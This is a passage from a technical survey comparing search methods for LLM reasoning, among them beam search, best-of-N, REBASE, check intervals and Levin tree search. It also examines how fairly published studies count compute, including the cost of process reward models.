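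The estimate that scoring adds 0.024% to the compute of value-guided search seems to follow the same rule, since 0.024% is one part in 4,096 and a block has 4,096 tokens. If the value function is the same size as the proposal model, counting every token it processes would put the added compute at about 100%. The added time is a much smaller percentage, because a model can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one by one.

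Beam search can't rank a level until its slowest branch has finished the current step, and this waiting adds time without adding computation. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured the delay in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, using a three-billion-parameter proposal model and a seven-billion-parameter PRM. The median share of running time lost to waiting was between 20% and 55%, depending on the test set and the number of branches, and it was higher on harder problems.

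A system can avoid the wait by assuming each branch will survive and extending it as soon as it finishes a step. With four branches, this raised the average number active at once from about three to six and required two to three times as many scoring calls. It was faster than ordinary beam search when the machine had few problems to solve, but slower when it had more than eight at once. Jeong and colleagues recover much of the loss by stopping branches that can no longer rank among the best, sharing work between identical texts, and scoring branches in larger batches.

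Their results also show how much the scorer can matter when search competes with a larger model. With one answer per problem, the small model solved 60.6% of MATH-500 and a 32-billion-parameter model solved 80.3%. With eight branches and the PRM, the small model solved 76.2%. The small model has three billion parameters and the PRM, which reads each branch once, has seven billion, so the search needs up to 8 × (3 + 7) = 80 units of arithmetic per token of solution length, compared with 32 for the large model. The search therefore used up to 2.5 times as much arithmetic and solved fewer problems on MATH-500, although it did slightly better than the large model on the easier GSM8K.

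### When beam search beats best-of-N

In principle, a beam can use far less compute than independent sampling. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model proposes the right one half the time at each step. A complete sample is correct about once in 1,000 attempts, so a 95% chance of at least one correct solution takes about 3,070 samples, or 30,700 steps. A beam of width 4 with eight proposals per state reaches 96% with 296 steps, provided that the right partial solution always ranks in the top four. He et al. describe such savings as a fundamental advantage of beam search over methods that judge only complete answers. In practice, a process reward model doesn't always rank partial solutions well enough to achieve them.

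In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared the methods on 500 competition problems, using a PaLM 2 model and budgets of up to 256 generations. They counted a beam search with N candidates as N generations, the same as N complete samples, and lookahead search as N × (k + 1) because of its k extra steps. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods with the same budget.

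They attribute the decline to flaws in the PRM that a stronger search exploits. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps.

The pattern also depended on difficulty, measured by how often the model solved each problem in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest of the five difficulty levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two, where the model seldom found the answer on its own, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

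Choosing search settings by problem difficulty roughly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the generations, for example 16 instead of 64. However, Snell and colleagues did not count the compute for running the PRM or for estimating difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, eight times the largest search budget. The method saves compute overall only if a system can estimate difficulty with much less compute.

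### Dividing the budget by score

A beam gives every surviving state the same number of continuations. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, introduced REBASE, which gives more continuations to states with higher scores. If B is the number of continuations available on a level, state j gets

B · exp(R_j / T) / Σ_k exp(R_k / T),

rounded to a whole number. R_j is the state's PRM score, and a lower temperature T concentrates the budget on the best states. With B = 8, T = 0.2 and scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the states get six, one, one and zero continuations. A beam of width 2 would give four each to the first two.

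Wu and colleagues compared REBASE with independent sampling on MATH-500, using a vote weighted by the PRM in both cases.

| Proposal model | Sampling | REBASE | Reported compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 42.8% (256 solutions) | 45.0% (32 solutions) | 84% |
| Llemma, 7 billion | 45.5% (256 solutions) | 46.8% (32 solutions) | 85% |
| Llemma, 34 billion | 46.7% (64 solutions) | 49.2% (32 solutions) | 41% |

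REBASE's advantage came mainly from the harder problems, which agrees with the 2024 results for beam search. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) did worse than sampling at every budget because it spent much of its compute on trial completions and left many solutions unfinished. The study shows that a tree search can beat sampling. It didn't test an ordinary beam with a PRM, so it doesn't show whether REBASE divides the budget better than a beam does.

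The reported compute apparently excludes the PRM, which has 34 billion parameters. A solution from the larger Llemma model takes 4.8 times as much compute as one from the smaller, almost exactly the ratio of their sizes. Including the PRM, which both models share, would have made that ratio much closer to one. The comparison between REBASE and sampling probably still holds, since the weighted vote also needs a score for every sample.

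The omission matters more for the paper's finding that the small Llemma model matches the large one with half the compute. At that ratio, the small model writes about 2.4 times as many tokens. If the PRM reads all of them, the small model needs about 1.5 times the large one's compute.

### How often to check

Checking less often reduces the number of scoring calls, and it can also reduce the amount of text the search generates. Chen and colleagues varied the interval g between checks. After each ranking, every surviving solution continues alone for g − 1 steps, then branches into b versions for the next ranking. The search therefore generates an average of

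K · (g − 1 + b) / g

steps per level. With K = 16 and b = 4, this is 64 when g = 1, which is ordinary beam search, and 32 when g = 3. Most of the saving comes from branching less often, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fewer checks.

The best interval between checks, g, depended on the models. A strong seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with a small PRM did best on MATH-500 with g = 3, reaching about 88% accuracy, slightly more than ordinary beam search, with a quarter of the compute. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters did best with g = 2, and g = 4 was harmful. A general three-billion-parameter Llama model needed a check after every step, presumably because it makes mistakes sooner, so an unchecked stretch is more likely to contain one.

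Chen and colleagues then chose the interval separately for each difficulty level and budget, using 250 other problems. The table gives results on MATH-500 for the seven-billion-parameter model. DVTS, which splits the beam search into subtrees, used the same estimated compute as beam search, and best-of-N used almost the same amount.

| Generations | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS | Chosen interval | Compute relative to beam search |
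|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 59% |

Beam search trails best-of-N at the smallest budget here and leads at the two larger ones, the reverse of the 2024 pattern. The gaps are only 3 to 10 problems out of 500, but they don't suggest a general budget beyond which beam search stops helping. The proposal model and the PRM both affect the result. When Dalal and colleagues widened a beam guided by a PRM, the weakest of their three proposal models gained most. Cinquin and colleagues found no tree search that beat best-of-8 with their pair of models.

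Difficulty doesn't reliably predict the best interval either. Within MATH, harder problems needed more frequent checks, but on AIME, which is harder than MATH, longer intervals between checks often did better at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME problems benefit from broader exploration, or that the PRM's scores are less reliable there. Their method also relies on the dataset's difficulty labels, which a new problem wouldn't have.

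At large compute budgets, a seven-billion-parameter process reward model that checked every second step reached higher accuracy than a 1.5-billion-parameter one that checked every step. Adding more branches at each check helped little.

### A search with a guarantee

Unlike a beam, Levin tree search never gives up a state for ranking low, although it too uses only the proposal model's probabilities. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, keep every waiting state in one queue and always extend the one with the lowest cost

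d / π,

where d is the number of steps taken and π is the product of their probabilities. The search reaches a solution with depth d and probability π after at most d/π expansions, where one expansion generates all the continuations of one state. For a two-step solution with probability 0.1, the limit is 2/0.1 = 20.

The proof is short:

1. Let c = d/π be the cost of the solution. Before reaching it, the search expands only states that cost c or less.
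2. Take the last expanded state on each branch. If its depth is d′ and its probability is π′, then d′ ≤ c · π′.
3. The path to that state contains d′ states after the root. The number of expanded states is therefore at most the sum of these depths, which is at most c times the sum of the probabilities.
4. These last states lie on separate branches, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The total is therefore at most c.

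In the example with first steps A, B and C, the steps have costs of 2, 3.3 and 5. If each step has two equally likely continuations, the two-step paths have costs of 8 from A, 13.3 from B and 20 from C. In a tree two steps deep, the search reaches the solution after at most nine expansions, while a beam of width 2 never finds it.

Ranking states by probability alone wouldn't give this guarantee. If a first step has probability 0.5 and leads to an endless chain of certain steps, every state on the chain has probability 0.5, and the search never tries a solution elsewhere with probability 0.25. Levin's cost rises with each step along the chain, so the search eventually tries the other solution. BFS-Prover's length correction favours deeper paths, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

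For a 20-step proof whose steps each have probability 0.3, the limit is about 570 billion expansions. It can't be improved much, because *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) also proves a lower bound on the number of expansions. For a variant of the cost, *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) proves that more than (θ − 1)/B states have a cost of θ or less, where B is the average number of continuations per state. A long proof is therefore practical to find only if the proposal model gives its steps high probabilities.

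Sampling can do better when there are many solutions. Suppose there are 1,000 ten-step solutions, each with probability 0.0001. Their total probability is 0.1, so sampling finds one in at most 10/0.1 = 100 steps on average, while Levin's limit is 10/0.0001 = 100,000 steps. Written mathematics resembles this case, because the same argument can be worded in many ways.

A language model can't list every possible next step, which weakens the guarantee. In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026), the model samples up to three steps per state, so the guarantee covers only solutions within the sampled tree. If the model misses the right step, the search can't recover the solution later, just as beam search can't recover one it has discarded.

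The tests used small language models with tight budgets. On block-stacking problems that need two moves, a beam of width 3 did about as well as Levin tree search, but it did worse on problems that need four. The results were similar whether the budget was measured in model queries or in seconds.

Part of the gap comes from scoring. In the beam search, the model also evaluated each step, so every step counted twice towards the query budget. Four levels with three proposals per state make up to 30 steps, which counted as 60. Ranking by log-probability would have avoided this double counting, so the experiment doesn't show how much search order alone matters.

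### What a fair comparison holds equal

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, say that differences in notation and test procedures make methods in this field hard to compare systematically. In geometry, a fair test of two search methods needs the same engine, hardware, time limit and problems, and equal effort in tuning each method. In written reasoning, the proposal model and the PRM should also be the same, unless the test is meant to compare them.

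Running time depends on the hardware and the problems. The first AlphaGeometry engine took about 28 times as long per run in Chervonyi and colleagues' test as in the HAGeo paper, which used a different machine and set of problems. Results also depend on tuning, because a beam width that works well with one compute budget may work poorly with another.

| Comparison | Held equal | Unequal or not counted |
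|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's model and human-designed heuristics | Engine, problems, approximate compute | Heuristics came from older work with another engine |
| AlphaGeometry2 and other geometry systems | Problems | Engine, hardware, time |
| HAGeo and random points | Engine, problems, number of attempts | Little of importance |
| HAGeo and AlphaGeometry | Problems, approximate time | Engine, and AlphaGeometry's beam was much narrower than usual |
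| TongGeometry with and without its value function | Engine, hardware, problems | Chance variation between runs |
| Snell and colleagues | Models, problems, generations | PRM calls, estimates of difficulty |
| Wu and colleagues, REBASE and sampling | Models, problems | Apparently the PRM's compute |
| Chen and colleagues | Models, problems, method for estimating compute | Most of the text the PRM reads |
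| Pendurkar and Sharon | Model, problems, query and time budgets | The beam used a different, more expensive score |

The fairest comparisons change one part of a single system, such as the source of HAGeo's points or TongGeometry's value function, and so measure what that part adds. None of them compares beam search guided by a trained model with HAGeo's heuristics on the same engine.
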